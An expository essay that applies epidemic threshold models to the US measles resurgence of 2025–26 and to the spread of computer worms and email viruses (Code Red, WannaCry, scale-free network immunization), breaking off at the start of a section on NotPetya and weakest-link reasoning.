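Measles cases in the United States rose from 285 in 2024 to 2,289 in 2025. The 2026 total had reached 6,943 by 3 December, the highest since 1991, according to Xinhua's *U.S. reports nearly 7,000 measles cases in 2026* (2026). The CDC had confirmed 12 deaths, while Parkinson (2026), in *Measles Update*, counts at least 15 in state health department reports.

Average coverage had also fallen, from 95.2% of kindergartners with MMR vaccination in 2019–20 to 92.4% in 2025–26, so the United States is not a pure example of high average coverage failing. If the whole population had the same immunity as kindergartners and mixed evenly, R would be about 1.6 at an R0 of 15, and an unchecked epidemic would infect some 20 million people. The actual number of cases is thousands of times smaller. Higher immunity among adults and the work of health departments must explain part of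 the gap, but the cases are also more concentrated than they would be if people mixed evenly.

Four states with only about 8% of the US population had 59% of the 5,838 measles cases recorded in 2026 by 19 November. El Cronista's *Measles cases in the U.S. top 5,800 in 2026* (2026) lists 1,605 in Pennsylvania, 670 in South Carolina, 657 in Wisconsin and 536 in Utah. Cases also cluster within states. Most of Minnesota's 245 cases are in Todd County, and almost none of the patients had received both recommended doses. The Texas outbreak of early 2025, which infected more than 700 people, started in a community that Crisp, Milton and colleagues describe as close-knit in *Initial Public Health Response to a Measles Outbreak* (2026).

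Outbreak sizes are similarly uneven. Most American outbreaks involve six people or fewer, usually in one household, as expected where R is far below 1. Yet the 43 outbreaks that began in 2026 had produced 5,228 cases by early December, an average of about 120, so a few very large outbreaks must account for most of the cases.

The vaccination status of the patients gives a further test. An effective vaccine would leave most patients unvaccinated under any pattern of mixing, so the exact proportion is more informative. With 92.4% coverage and 97% efficacy, 2.8% of people are vaccinated but still susceptible, and 7.6% are unvaccinated. If both groups were exposed equally often, vaccinated people would make up about 27% of cases. In the November figures they made up 4%. Either the vaccine is about 99.7% effective, or vaccinated people whose vaccine failed are much less exposed than unvaccinated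 people. Some of the difference has other causes, such as babies too young for the vaccine, mild cases that doctors miss, and the CDC's practice of counting patients of unknown status with the unvaccinated. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that unvaccinated people mostly caught measles from one another.

The American evidence is weaker than Ontario's on how far the virus spread beyond low-coverage communities, because the CDC's national count records whether patients were vaccinated but not the coverage in their communities. About 95% of the 2026 cases belong to identified outbreaks, but any three related cases count as an outbreak, wherever they occur. Parkinson also reports that cases outside known outbreaks rose from 210 to 330 in nine days at the end of November. These may be outbreak cases that investigators haven't linked yet. If they aren't, measles may be starting to spread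 more widely in a population whose average protection has fallen.

### Elimination status

Elimination means measles no longer circulates continuously in a country, although travellers may still bring it in. A country loses this status when the same strain spreads there continuously for at least 12 months. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), the WHO's regional office for the Americas, decides on the advice of an expert commission.

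Canada lost its measles elimination status in November 2025, and the Americas lost their regional status as a result, as PAHO announced in *PAHO calls for regional action as the Americas lose measles elimination status* (2025). The United States, Mexico and Bolivia lost theirs on 17 November 2026. In *Measles elimination status in the United States and Mexico* (2026), PAHO had dated the start of the US outbreak to 20 January 2025, so the outbreak reached 12 months in January 2026.

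As of early December 2026, neither Canada nor the United States has regained its measles elimination status. Canada's outbreak has ended, but the outbreak strain must stay absent for 12 months before the country can regain its status. The last linked cases date from August 2026, so August 2027 is about the earliest possible date. The United States must submit a corrective plan and then also go 12 months without domestic spread, according to CNA's *US loses measles elimination status after nearly three decades* (2026).

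The 12-month rule is a reasonable test of whether R has been above 1 somewhere. Measles generations are roughly two weeks apart, so a year contains about 26 of them. If R were 0.8 throughout, a single introduction would have at most a 0.3% chance of lasting that long. The rule is less reliable when neighbouring countries share a strain, because repeated introductions could look like one continuous chain.

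Mexico's outbreak was the largest of the three in North America. PAHO (2026) recorded 6,428 cases there in 2025, compared with 5,436 in Canada. It recorded another 12,120 cases in Mexico in the first 28 weeks of 2026. Across the Americas, 22 of the 29 people who died of measles in 2025 were Indigenous.

### Communities as links

These outbreaks don't contradict the threshold formula, which applies to a population that mixes. The relevant populations were often much smaller than a country, or lay across a border. For a community where 37% of people are immune, the formula predicts an epidemic. However, one could use this defence to explain away any failure by choosing a small enough population around the cases afterwards. The Canadian assessment is valuable because, before the outbreak began, it named under-vaccinated communities, along with health care settings, as places where measles would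 have major impacts.

Health authorities have adapted the target accordingly. In November 2025, PAHO's director called for 95% coverage with two doses "across all communities, without exception". This is partly weakest-link reasoning, since it allows for one unprotected person in twenty but no unprotected communities. Elimination status goes further, because a whole country loses it if a single chain of infection persists anywhere within its borders.

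An outbreak in one community exposes its neighbours to more infection, but their vaccines still work, so the least protected community does not determine how well the others are protected. In the example with 90% of contacts reserved, the epidemic infects nearly every susceptible person in the small community but only 230 of the 95,000 people outside it.

Clustering changes where another dose is most useful. In the example of two groups that never meet, making another 2,820 people immune in the small community would bring it to the threshold. Making 2,850 more people immune in the large group would completely protect everyone there but leave R in the small community at 9.5. Average immunity would rise to about 97% in either case.

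People in such clusters are often the hardest to vaccinate, for different reasons. *The 2025 United States Measles Crisis* describes families who lack transport or can't reach a clinic during its opening hours, religious and cultural communities that resist vaccination, and affluent, well-educated parts of California where parents claim exemptions based on their beliefs. Free clinics were available to Somali Americans in Minnesota in 2017, but fears about autism kept many from vaccinating, and an outbreak followed. An outbreak can also change people's minds. MMR uptake rose by 55% during New Mexico's 2025 outbreak, which ended at 99 cases, according to CIDRAP's *As US measles cases top 1,300, report details last year’s outbreak* (2026).

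## Code Red and WannaCry: patching a fraction of machines

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another without anyone having to open a file. The simplest worms pick network addresses at random and attack whatever they find there. Every machine such a worm can reach is equally likely to be its next target, which is the even mixing that the threshold formula assumes. Measles, by contrast, kept circulating in parts of Canada because people in under-vaccinated communities mostly met one another.

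Code Red in 2001 and WannaCry in 2017 both exploited flaws that Microsoft had already released patches for. Some owners had installed the patches, but many had not, and both worms spread around the world within hours. Each outbreak then slowed or stopped abruptly, for reasons that had little to do with patching.

### From scans to a reproduction number

A patch makes a machine immune, provided the worm has no other way in (NotPetya, the subject of a later section, did have one). Cleaning or disconnecting an infected machine is removal. What remains is the initial infection rate, K, the number of machines that one infected machine infects per hour while almost all the others are still uninfected. For a random scanner,

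K = scans per hour × (vulnerable machines ÷ all addresses).

Code Red attacked IIS, Microsoft's web server software. About 360,000 machines were vulnerable, out of 2³² (roughly 4.3 billion) possible internet addresses, so about one scan in 11,900 found a target. Moore, Shannon and claffy, in *Code-Red*, measured about 11 scans per second from each infected machine. At that rate, a machine made 39,600 scans an hour and found about 3.3 targets, so K was about 3.3.

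Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, estimated K from the worm's growth instead. If a is the share of vulnerable machines already infected, a share a of each machine's hits are wasted on machines that have the worm, so

da/dt = Ka(1 − a).

They fitted this equation to the scans arriving each hour at one organization, the Chemical Abstracts Service, and got a K of about 1.8. At that rate infections double every 23 minutes.

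The fitted value is about half the calculated one, but the worm's design may explain the gap. According to *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2002), each copy ran 99 scanning threads, and a thread could wait up to 21 seconds for an address to answer. If no address answered, a copy could make 4.7 scans per second, and K would be 1.4. A K of 1.8 is therefore plausible, though the true figure could be somewhat higher.

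R0 is K times the average number of hours a machine stays infected before it is cleaned. Staniford and colleagues left cleaning out of their model, so their K of 1.8 per hour could give very different thresholds. If machines stay infected for a day, R0 is 1.8 × 24, or about 43, and the threshold is 98%. If they stay infected for an hour, R0 is 1.8 and the threshold is 44%.

These percentages refer to the machines still vulnerable when the outbreak began. The 360,000 excludes machines patched earlier, so R0 in the strict sense, with no machine patched, was higher.

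With a fraction v of the machines patched and an average infection lasting D hours, the worm dies out if

K(1 − v)D < 1.

| Share of machines patched | Longest average infection that keeps R below 1 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 33 minutes |
| 50% | 67 minutes |
| 80% | 2.8 hours |
| 90% | 5.6 hours |
| 98% | 28 hours |

Patching and fast cleaning can therefore substitute for each other. Halving the number of unpatched machines doubles the time administrators have to clean each infected one. If cleaning takes five hours and nobody has patched, R is 9. If 90% of machines are patched but cleaning takes a day, R is 4.3. If 90% are patched and cleaning takes five hours, R is 0.9.

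Cleaning works less well when it leaves the machine vulnerable. Code Red existed only in a computer's memory, so a reboot erased it, but the machine could catch it again. Once nearly every vulnerable machine has the worm, a freshly rebooted one is hit K times an hour, or about every 33 minutes. Moore and colleagues report that many machines became infected while their owners were installing the patch. Rebooting lowers R, and frequent enough reboots would end an outbreak, but the worm keeps circulating if R stays above 1. With hourly reboots and no patching, R is 1.8 and about 44% of the machines would be infected at any given time, indefinitely.

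### 19 July 2001

The security company eEye disclosed the IIS flaw on 18 June 2001, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later. The first version of Code Red appeared around 12 July but barely spread because of a bug. Every copy seeded its random number generator with the same fixed values, so all the copies attacked the same lists of addresses and mostly reached machines that were already infected or not vulnerable.

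A corrected version began spreading at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July. It was nearly identical to the first and spread among much the same machines, with the same patches, but each of its copies scanned a different set of addresses. Moore and colleagues counted more than 359,000 infected addresses in under 14 hours, with a peak of over 2,000 new infections a minute.

Many of the victims were home and small-business computers. The number of active infections rose at about 8 a.m. local time and fell in the evening, although businesses rarely switch off a real web server at night. Moore and colleagues suspect that the machines following this daily pattern were office desktops whose users did not know they were running a web server. Such users had little reason to look for a patch.

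At midnight UTC the worm stopped spreading, because its author had programmed it to spend the following days attacking the White House website. It isn't clear how many vulnerable machines were still uninfected. Staniford and colleagues concluded that Code Red had found most of the vulnerable machines, since the number of copies had stopped growing a few hours earlier. Zou and colleagues estimated that it had infected only about 60% of the vulnerable machines online at 19:00 UTC. They point out that scanning declined in the few hours before midnight, which cannot happen in a model where machines stay infected and keep scanning at the same rate. They attribute the decline to owners cleaning, patching and filtering, and to the flood of scans, which overloaded some routers and slowed the worm.

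In the model that Zou and colleagues fitted to the outbreak, the initial infection rate is 16 times the cleaning rate. That implies an R0 of 16 and a threshold of 94%, and with a K of 1.8 it corresponds to infections lasting about nine hours. This is weak evidence, because they chose the parameters to match the data. They also assumed that more than 150,000 machines had stopped spreading the worm before midnight, mostly because people intervened. Moore and colleagues found that most infected machines stopped in the last hour, and attributed this to the worm's programmed stop. Some machines with fast clocks may have reached that stop early. If so, owners were cleaning machines more slowly than Zou and colleagues assumed, and the threshold was closer to 98%.

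### The second outbreak

A few infected machines with the wrong date kept the worm alive until 1 August, when it was programmed to start spreading again. The comparison is unusually good because the same worm was now spreading through a partly patched population.

When the worm returned on 1 August, it infected about 275,000 addresses, 23% fewer than in July. Staniford and colleagues fitted a K of 0.7 to the new outbreak, 39% of the July value, and inferred that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable systems. Moore and colleagues probed 10,000 randomly chosen July victims every day and found that patching had risen by only about 1.5% a day in late July, and that about 32% had the patch when the worm returned.

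The three figures probably differ because they measure different things. Filtering traffic and disconnecting machines slow a worm but aren't counted as patches, and the survey covered only machines that Code Red had already infected. None of the three figures is close to the threshold. If infections last a day, even fixing 61% of the machines leaves R at about 17.

The fixes slowed the worm. At a K of 0.7, infections double every 59 minutes instead of every 23. The busiest hour on 1 August had 29,710 new infections, while the July peak was 2,000 a minute, equivalent to 120,000 an hour. Patching lowers the peak because it leaves fewer machines to infect and each copy takes longer to find one. In the simple model, halving the number of vulnerable machines cuts the peak rate of new infections to a quarter.

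The next table shows how different levels of patching would affect a worm with a K of 1.8, assuming infections last a day on average and owners patch each machine when they clean it. The last column comes from Kermack and McKendrick's final-size equation.

| Share patched beforehand | R | Time for infections to double | Share of unpatched machines eventually infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 43 | 24 minutes | over 99% |
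| 50% | 22 | 48 minutes | over 99% |
| 90% | 4.3 | 5 hours | 99% |
| 95% | 2.2 | 14 hours | 84% |
| 97% | 1.3 | 2.3 days | 42% |
| 98% | 0.9 | infections decline | no epidemic |

Patching 90% of machines protects those machines, but it does almost nothing to keep the rest from eventually catching the worm. Nearly all the herd effect comes from the last few percentage points of coverage. Below that level, patching some machines mainly delays the infection of the others.

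When infections double every 24 minutes, an outbreak that starts at midnight may be over before administrators arrive at work. When they double every five or fourteen hours, owners can patch and clean machines while the worm is still rare, which may bring R below 1 before most machines are infected. Owners were slow to respond to Code Red, though. Despite heavy news coverage of its expected return, the patched share of machines in the survey rose substantially, from 32% to 64%, only after the worm was spreading again.

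An attacker can also take away the extra time. Staniford and colleagues describe a worm that starts with a list of 10,000 to 50,000 likely targets. Each copy gives half of its remaining list to the next machine it infects, so the worm can infect every vulnerable machine on the list within seconds. Without the list, the first 10,000 infections would take about five hours at a K of 1.8. Faster scanning also speeds up the spread, and it raises the threshold. A worm that made 1,000 scans a second against the Code Red population would have a K of about 300, and if infections lasted a day, the threshold would be 99.99%.

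Patching also varied by country. By 14 August, owners had patched 66% of the machines infected in July in the United Kingdom, but only 20% in South Korea and 13% in China. Such clusters matter less for a worm that scans at random than for measles, because an infected machine in Seoul is as likely to attack one in London as one next door. But on 4 August someone released Code Red II, an unrelated worm that used the same flaw and aimed seven-eighths of its scans at addresses numerically close to its own. That worm could keep spreading within a poorly patched network, much as measles can in an under-vaccinated town.

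### Removal in minutes

If people cannot patch quickly enough, the alternative is to shorten infections. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated an automatic system that detects each infected machine and has every other machine block its traffic. Their worm made 10 scans a second, for a K of 3.0, so R should fall below 1 when the average infection lasts less than 20 minutes. Blocking did contain the simulated worm at any reaction time under 20 minutes. With the lower K of 1.8, the limit would be 33 minutes.

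They also tried filtering traffic by its content. Once someone has identified the worm's code, a filter can block every copy of it, including copies from infected machines nobody has detected. This works like vaccinating everyone at once, and it succeeded even when the filters started two hours after the first infection.

Both results assume that every machine takes part. When the filters covered the customer networks of three quarters of the networks that make up the internet, the worm could still infect over a quarter of the vulnerable machines within a day. Placing the filters at the 40 best-connected internet service providers kept infections under 5%, because so much traffic passes through those providers. But when the worm made 60 scans a second, even filters at the top 100 providers could not keep infections below 10%, however quickly they reacted. In this simulation, infected machines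 stay infected, so they keep scanning through the few unfiltered paths.

Another option is to limit how many addresses each machine can contact. Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, show that a random-scanning worm is certain to die out if each infected machine makes no more scans than it takes, on average, to find one vulnerable machine. For Code Red, the limit is 11,930 scans, which an infected machine making 11 scans a second would reach in 18 minutes.

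They propose limiting each machine to contacting 10,000 different addresses over several weeks, which they argue would rarely interfere with normal use. R would then be 0.84, and an outbreak starting from one machine would reach about six on average. They calculate a 99% chance that the total would stay below 360. The limit requires no patch or knowledge of the worm, and it works equally well against slow scanners because it restricts the number of scans rather than their speed.

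Coverage is again the difficulty. If some machines have the limit and the others can scan freely for a day, the average number of new infections per infected machine is a weighted average of 0.84 (with the limit) and 43 (without it). That average falls below 1 only if more than 99% of the vulnerable machines have the limit.

*Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models* (2022) presents a model in which infected machines sometimes go dormant before resuming their attacks. It fits recorded WannaCry attacks much better than four standard epidemic models do. The pauses slow the worm but don't change the condition for an epidemic, which still depends on the infection rate, the recovery rate and the structure of the network. They help defenders only if someone uses the time to clean the machine.

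### WannaCry

WannaCry was ransomware, a program that encrypts the victim's files and demands payment to restore them. It spread as a worm through a flaw in Windows file sharing, using an attack that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked. Microsoft had released a patch in March 2017, about two months before the outbreak on 12 May. WannaCry is commonly estimated to have infected more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries, including many in Britain's National Health Service.

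The spread largely stopped that afternoon because Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher who used the pseudonym MalwareTech, registered a web domain. In *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017), he describes running a sample of the worm and noticing that it tried to contact an unregistered domain. He registered it to track infections, as he had done with several thousand others in the previous year, without knowing that WannaCry would shut itself down if the connection succeeded. He learned this hours later, when he ran the program again with the domain blocked and it encrypted his test machine.

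He believes that the check was a clumsy attempt to avoid analysis. Some laboratory systems answer every request for a web address, even one that doesn't exist, so a reply would have indicated that a researcher was studying the program. Registering the domain made every connected machine look like such a laboratory. According to Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017), researchers register suspicious domains so routinely that someone was bound to register this one.

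The domain acted as a second kind of immunity, and its effect multiplied with that of patching, as containment did with vaccination against smallpox. Within hours it protected nearly all unpatched machines, and R collapsed without any change in patch coverage. Unpatched machines that couldn't reach the domain, for example because a firewall blocked it, were still vulnerable.

This protection depended on a domain check that the worm's creators could remove, as MalwareTech warned when he urged people to patch. Three days after the outbreak, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reported a new sample that checked a different domain. The company registered the new domain and saw about one connection a second. A version with no check would have spread freely among unpatched machines, but the patch would have stopped any version that relied on the same flaw.

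WannaCry's rapid growth shows that R was above 1, so patch coverage after two months was below whatever the threshold was. Calculating how far below would require reliable values for K and for how long machines stayed infected, which may have been a shorter time than with Code Red because WannaCry displayed a ransom note. The halt is even weaker evidence about patching, since it would have happened at almost any level of coverage. The infection count doesn't show how large the epidemic would have become either, because researchers estimated it from connections to the domain, and some of those came from copies that shut down without doing damage.

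Some owners could not have patched in time, because Microsoft no longer supported Windows XP or Windows Server 2003 and made a patch for them generally available only after the outbreak had begun. Until then, owners of those machines had to upgrade or find some other defence.

### Does partial patching stop worms?

Partial patching stopped neither Code Red nor WannaCry. Code Red stopped in July because it was programmed to stop spreading partway through each month. It came back in August, when perhaps a third to 60% of the vulnerable machines had been fixed, and Staniford and colleagues observed it returning every month after that. The July pause removed nearly all the active copies, but a few machines with wrong clocks restarted the epidemic because R was still above 1. Had R been below 1, the same machines would have caused only short chains of infection.

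The threshold formula predicts this failure, which is evidence against treating any large patched fraction as sufficient. When a worm is fast and machines stay infected for a day, patching 60% of them only delays the spread, and patching 90% delays it longer. After Code Red, *we should all be uncomfortable with the extent to which luck* (claffy, 2001) passed on a warning to network operators that the internet's stability owed too much to luck and too little to diligence. WannaCry's kill switch suggests that this was still true sixteen years later.

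Partial patching may have stopped many worms, but they would be hard to find. A worm with an R below 1 infects a few machines and disappears, and researchers are unlikely to write a case study of it. Zou and colleagues say that new viruses and worms appeared almost every day and that most died out without infecting many computers, which they credit to cleaning, patching and other human countermeasures. They don't say how much each contributed, and a worm can also fail for reasons unrelated to any defence. The first version of Code Red barely spread among hundreds of thousands of unpatched machines because of a bug in its random number generator.

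## Email viruses: protecting the most connected hosts

An email virus arrives as an attachment and, when someone opens it, sends copies of itself to the addresses stored on that person's computer. Code Red was equally likely to attack any address on the internet, but an email virus can only reach people its victims already write to, and some people appear in far more address books than others. Defenders who calculate R0 from the average number of contacts will therefore badly underestimate how many hosts they must protect at random. The same unevenness means that protecting a few well-connected hosts can stop a virus that would still spread if 90% of hosts were protected at random.

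### Why were computer viruses so rare?

Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White, of IBM, built epidemic models of computer viruses in the early 1990s, when most viruses travelled on floppy disks. *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) describes a virus as having a birth rate, the rate at which an infected machine infects others, and a death rate, the rate at which people find and clean infected machines. The birth rate divided by the death rate is R0, so the threshold is the same as for a disease.

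IBM also had six years of incident reports covering several hundred thousand PCs. Fewer than 10% of the thousands of known viruses had appeared in those reports, and ten viruses caused over two thirds of the past year's incidents. Even the most common viruses infected only a small percentage of machines.

An infection level as low as one machine in a thousand was hard to explain. A cleaned machine can usually catch a virus again, so in the simplest model the infected share of machines settles at 1 − 1/R0. If R0 is 5, that share is 80%. For it to be one in a thousand, R0 would have to be 1.001, and nearly every virus in circulation would need an R0 similarly close to 1. White (1998), in *Open Problems in Computer Virus Research*, called this "a coincidence too remarkable to believe" and concluded that something was wrong with the model.

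White suggested that computers might change before a virus could reach its equilibrium. The Brain virus, for example, spread when people started their PCs from a floppy disk, and it nearly disappeared once PCs started from hard disks. But this would not explain why so few viruses took off at all. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) says this was partly because many viruses were below the threshold. It also suggests that businesses had few infections because staff who found one infected machine checked the machines around it, much as smallpox teams vaccinated the contacts of each case.

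A single clean-up was less effective. In early 1992, news reports warned that the Michelangelo virus would destroy data on 6 March, and people around the world checked their machines. For every copy of Michelangelo, they found about three of another virus, Stoned. Reported incidents fell for a few months and then rose again, as one would expect if the clean-up had removed infections without bringing R below 1.

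### Thresholds on a network

In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (2001), the physicists Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani analysed reports of 814 viruses from 1996 to 2000. Strains typically survived for six to 14 months, although antivirus software was usually available within days or weeks of the first report. They proposed that the models were wrong to give every machine a similar number of links, and argued that viruses could persist at low levels because a few hosts had a very large number of links.

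Let k be the number of links a host has, and let λ be the rate at which the virus crosses a link divided by the rate at which infected hosts recover. If the virus crosses a given link once every 50 days on average, and owners clean an infected machine after 10 days, λ is 0.2. An infected host with k links infects about λk others.

The next step is to work out how many links an infected host has. A host with 200 links is 50 times as likely to be at the end of a randomly chosen link as a host with four. Since the virus travels along links, it reaches hosts in proportion to k, and the average number of links among the hosts it reaches is ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩, where the brackets mean an average over all hosts. Therefore

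R0 = λ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩,

and the virus can persist if

λ > ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩.

If every host has the same number of links, ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ is simply k. If a few hosts have very many links, squaring makes them dominate ⟨k²⟩, and the threshold for λ becomes very small. The extreme case is a scale-free network, in which the share of hosts with k links is proportional to 1 over a power of k, such as 1/k³. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani show in *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks* that when this power is between 2 and 3, ⟨k²⟩ grows without limit as the network grows, and the threshold approaches zero. When the power is above 3, the threshold no longer approaches zero.

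This offers an answer to White's puzzle, because low prevalence in a scale-free network doesn't require an R0 of almost exactly 1. If hosts average six links, the approximate formula puts the infected share at 0.25% when λ is 0.05 and at 7% when λ is 0.1. If every host had exactly six links, the virus would die out in both cases. But the infected share still changes a great deal when λ doubles, and nobody had measured the network over which people exchanged floppy disks. White's suggestion that computers changed too quickly for viruses to reach equilibrium could also be part of the explanation.

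### Ten hubs among a thousand hosts

Suppose 990 hosts have 4 links each and 10 hubs have 200 each. The average number of links is 5.96, but ⟨k²⟩ is 415.84, so the threshold for λ is 5.96/415.84, or about 0.014. The hubs make up 1% of the hosts and have 34% of all link ends. A host the virus reaches has 70 links on average, nearly 12 times the network average.

With λ at 0.2, R0 is 14, and random protection must cover about 93% of hosts (1 − 1/14). Assuming that every host had the average 5.96 links would give an R0 of 1.2 and a threshold of only 16%.

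Once the ten hubs are protected, the virus can infect only hosts with four links each. About a third of those links lead to hubs, so the virus can't spread through them. *Immunization of complex networks*, by Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, gives a formula that puts the new threshold for λ at 0.33.

| Hosts protected | Threshold for λ | R when λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.014 | 14 |
| 50%, at random | 0.029 | 7 |
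| 93%, at random | 0.20 | just under 1 |
| The 10 hubs (1%) | 0.33 | 0.6 |

However, defenders have to protect nearly all the hubs. If they protect only five of the ten, R is still about 7. In a larger network with the same proportions, they would have to protect about 97% of the hubs to bring R below 1 without protecting any other hosts.

These calculations rely on a mean-field assumption, which replaces the actual map of links with averages. It treats all hosts with the same number of links as equally likely to be infected, and it ignores that a newly infected host has at least one infected neighbour, the one it caught the virus from. If hosts can't be reinfected and don't pass the virus back to the host it came from, R0 in the example falls from 14 to about 11.5 and the random coverage needed falls from 93% to 91%, so the correction makes little difference here.

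Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani also ran simulations with λ at 0.25 and an average of six links per host. In a network where hosts had similar numbers of links, the virus died out once about 38% were immune, and choosing the best-connected hosts first gave no advantage. In a scale-free network, protecting the best-connected 16% was enough, while random protection reduced infections only slowly. They found the same pattern on a 6,313-node map of the internet, where randomly protecting a quarter of the nodes reduced infections by less than half.

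### Finding hubs without a map

Usually, nobody has a list of everyone's contacts. In 2003, Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham proposed a method that doesn't need one, called acquaintance immunization, in *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations*. Defenders choose hosts at random, pick a random contact of each, and protect those contacts instead of the hosts they first chose. This works because hubs are on many hosts' contact lists, so they are picked far more often than other hosts.

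In a network of 100,000 hosts with the same proportions as before, 1,000 are hubs. If defenders ask 12,000 random hosts to name a contact, about 4,000 of the answers will be hubs. Each hub is named four times on average, and only about 2% are never named. The other 8,000 answers name about 7,600 different ordinary hosts, since some are named twice. Protecting every named host covers about 9% of the network and lowers R from 14 to roughly 0.8. This requires protecting nearly nine times as many hosts as targeting the hubs directly, but less than a tenth as many as random protection.

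Cohen and colleagues calculated the coverage needed in scale-free networks and checked it in simulations with a million hosts. Acquaintance immunization required about 25% coverage, compared with nearly 100% for random immunization. Those figures are for a virus that crosses every link it can, and stopping a less infectious virus requires less coverage. Protecting only hosts that at least two others have named reduces the required coverage further but requires asking more hosts.

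Another advantage is that people report on their contacts rather than on themselves. Someone who wanted a scarce vaccine could exaggerate how many people they meet, but would find it harder to get many acquaintances to name them.

Gallos, Liljeros and colleagues (2007), in *Improving immunization strategies*, similarly put the coverage needed for acquaintance immunization at 20–25%. In their own method, each person is asked to name a contact who has more contacts than they do. In tests on three real social networks, this was almost as efficient as protecting the best-connected people directly, but it requires people to judge how well connected their acquaintances are.

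More information generally allows better targeting. According to *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), one of the most effective strategies protects the hosts that lie on the largest number of shortest paths between other hosts, but this requires a map of the whole network. Where some links carry much more contact than others, protecting the neighbours with the strongest links works better than protecting random ones.

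### Address books at a university

An email virus spreads through a social network recorded in address books, which is entirely separate from the cables and routers that carry the messages. In *Email networks and the spread of computer viruses*, Newman, Forrest and Balthrop (2002) therefore disagreed with Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, who had assumed that the network of email contacts has essentially the same structure as the internet. Newman and his colleagues reconstructed an address-book network from a large university computer system, keeping the 16,881 users who had read their email in the previous 90 days.

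The network was uneven but not scale-free. Only about a quarter of the users had an address book, with 12 entries on average, and very large address books were rarer than in a power law distribution. Cohen and colleagues nevertheless list email among the scale-free networks, citing a study of messages people sent. Both findings may be right, since someone can write to many people who aren't in their address book. Address books are the better guide to viruses that take their targets from them.

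Address-book links also have a direction. If Alice has Bob's address but he doesn't have hers, a virus can pass from her to him but not back. Only 23% of links in this network went both ways. A user with a large address book can spread a virus widely only if it reaches them first. It usually could, because people with large address books also tended to appear in many other people's address books.

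Newman and colleagues then considered the worst case, a virus that infects everyone in every address book it reaches. It could infect about 54% of the users. Protecting users at random reduced the largest possible outbreak only slowly, but protecting those with the largest address books first made it negligible once about 10% of users were immune.

This is good evidence that targeting hubs can work even when a network isn't scale-free. But the test covered only one university and left out links to people outside it, so the 10% may not apply to other networks. It also required the defenders to know the size of every address book. Administrators of a central email system might have that information, but nobody has it for the whole internet.

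### When hubs matter less

Only an infinitely large scale-free network has no threshold. In a real network, no host can have more links than there are other hosts, so ⟨k²⟩ is finite and protecting some fraction of hosts at random is enough to stop a virus. For the scale-free network with six links per host on average, the approximate formula gives a threshold for λ of 0.048 if there are a million hosts. At a λ of 0.25, random protection would have to cover about 81% of them.

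Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani argue in *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks* that ignoring the hubs leads to large errors even in a finite network. In a network of 10,000 hosts where the share with k links falls as 1/k^2.5, the threshold for the spreading rate λ, above which a virus can persist, is about a tenth of what it would be if links were spread evenly. A virus with an R0 of 1.2, calculated as if links were spread evenly, would actually have an R0 of about 12, and stopping it would require protecting 92% of hosts at random instead of 17%.

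The arrangement of links matters as well as their number. In most social networks, an infected person's contacts often know each other, so they may already have caught the virus from one another. The formula ignores this. *Epidemic threshold in structured scale-free networks* reports simulations in which strong clustering, together with a correlation between neighbouring hosts' numbers of links, restored a threshold even in a scale-free network.

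The formula also assumes that a host with 50 times as many links infects 50 times as many others. That is plausible for a program that emails a whole address book, but the Melissa virus of 1999 sent itself only to the first 50 entries in each address list, and a person with 200 acquaintances can't meet all of them every day. *Behaviors of susceptible-infected epidemics on scale-free networks with identical infectivity* examines a model at the opposite extreme, in which every infected host makes the same number of attempts however many links it has. Protecting the best-connected 0.1% of hosts sharply slowed the infection in the standard model but had much less effect in this one.

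In the example with ten hubs, the hubs still catch the virus more often than other hosts, because 34% of link ends belong to them, but once infected they spread it no faster. Protecting them reduces R by 34%, compared with 96% when every link carries the virus at the full rate. Protecting a hub still reduces R far more than protecting a random host, but protecting all ten is no longer enough to stop a virus with a high R0. A channel that many AI agents read is closer to the standard model, because one message can reach all of them.

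### When the infection finds the hubs

When immunity comes from infection, uneven contact can lower the herd immunity threshold, because the most active people tend to catch a disease first and they contribute most to its spread. In 2020 the mathematicians Tom Britton, Frank Ball and Pieter Trapman estimated this effect for Covid-19, assuming an R0 of 2.5. With even mixing, the threshold would be 60%. When they allowed for differences in age and social activity, R fell to 1 after about 43% of people had been infected.

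Most of the difference came from variation in activity. In the model, half the population had average activity, a quarter had twice as much and a quarter had half as much. If people mix in proportion to their activity and age is left out, R falls to 1 when 46% of the population has been infected, made up of about 70% of the most active group, 45% of the middle group and 26% of the least active group.

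Britton and colleagues presented the 43% as an illustration rather than a best estimate. The figure depends on the assumed activity levels and on the same people staying the most active, but someone who meets many people one year may meet few the next. As with even mixing, an unchecked epidemic would continue well past the threshold.

The lower threshold doesn't apply to random vaccination, which reaches the same share of active and inactive people. Each dose removes an average amount of transmission, so the required coverage is still 60%. Vaccinating a random 43% would leave R at 2.5 × 0.57, or about 1.4. A vaccination programme would have to reach the most active people first to need fewer doses.

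## NotPetya: when one unprotected machine is enough

In the outbreaks described so far, protected hosts stayed protected when their neighbours became infected. NotPetya, a destructive program that spread through company networks in June 2017, could infect even machines that had the relevant patch. It stole administrators' login details from the machines it infected and used them to enter others. One infected machine could therefore expose a whole network, as expected from weakest-link reasoning.

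### Where weakest-link reasoning comes from

The theory began in the economics of public goods, which benefit everyone in a group whether or not they helped to provide them. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what people contribute. Jack Hirshleifer argued in 1983 that some goods don't add up in this way. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, writes the weakest-link case as

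X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ),

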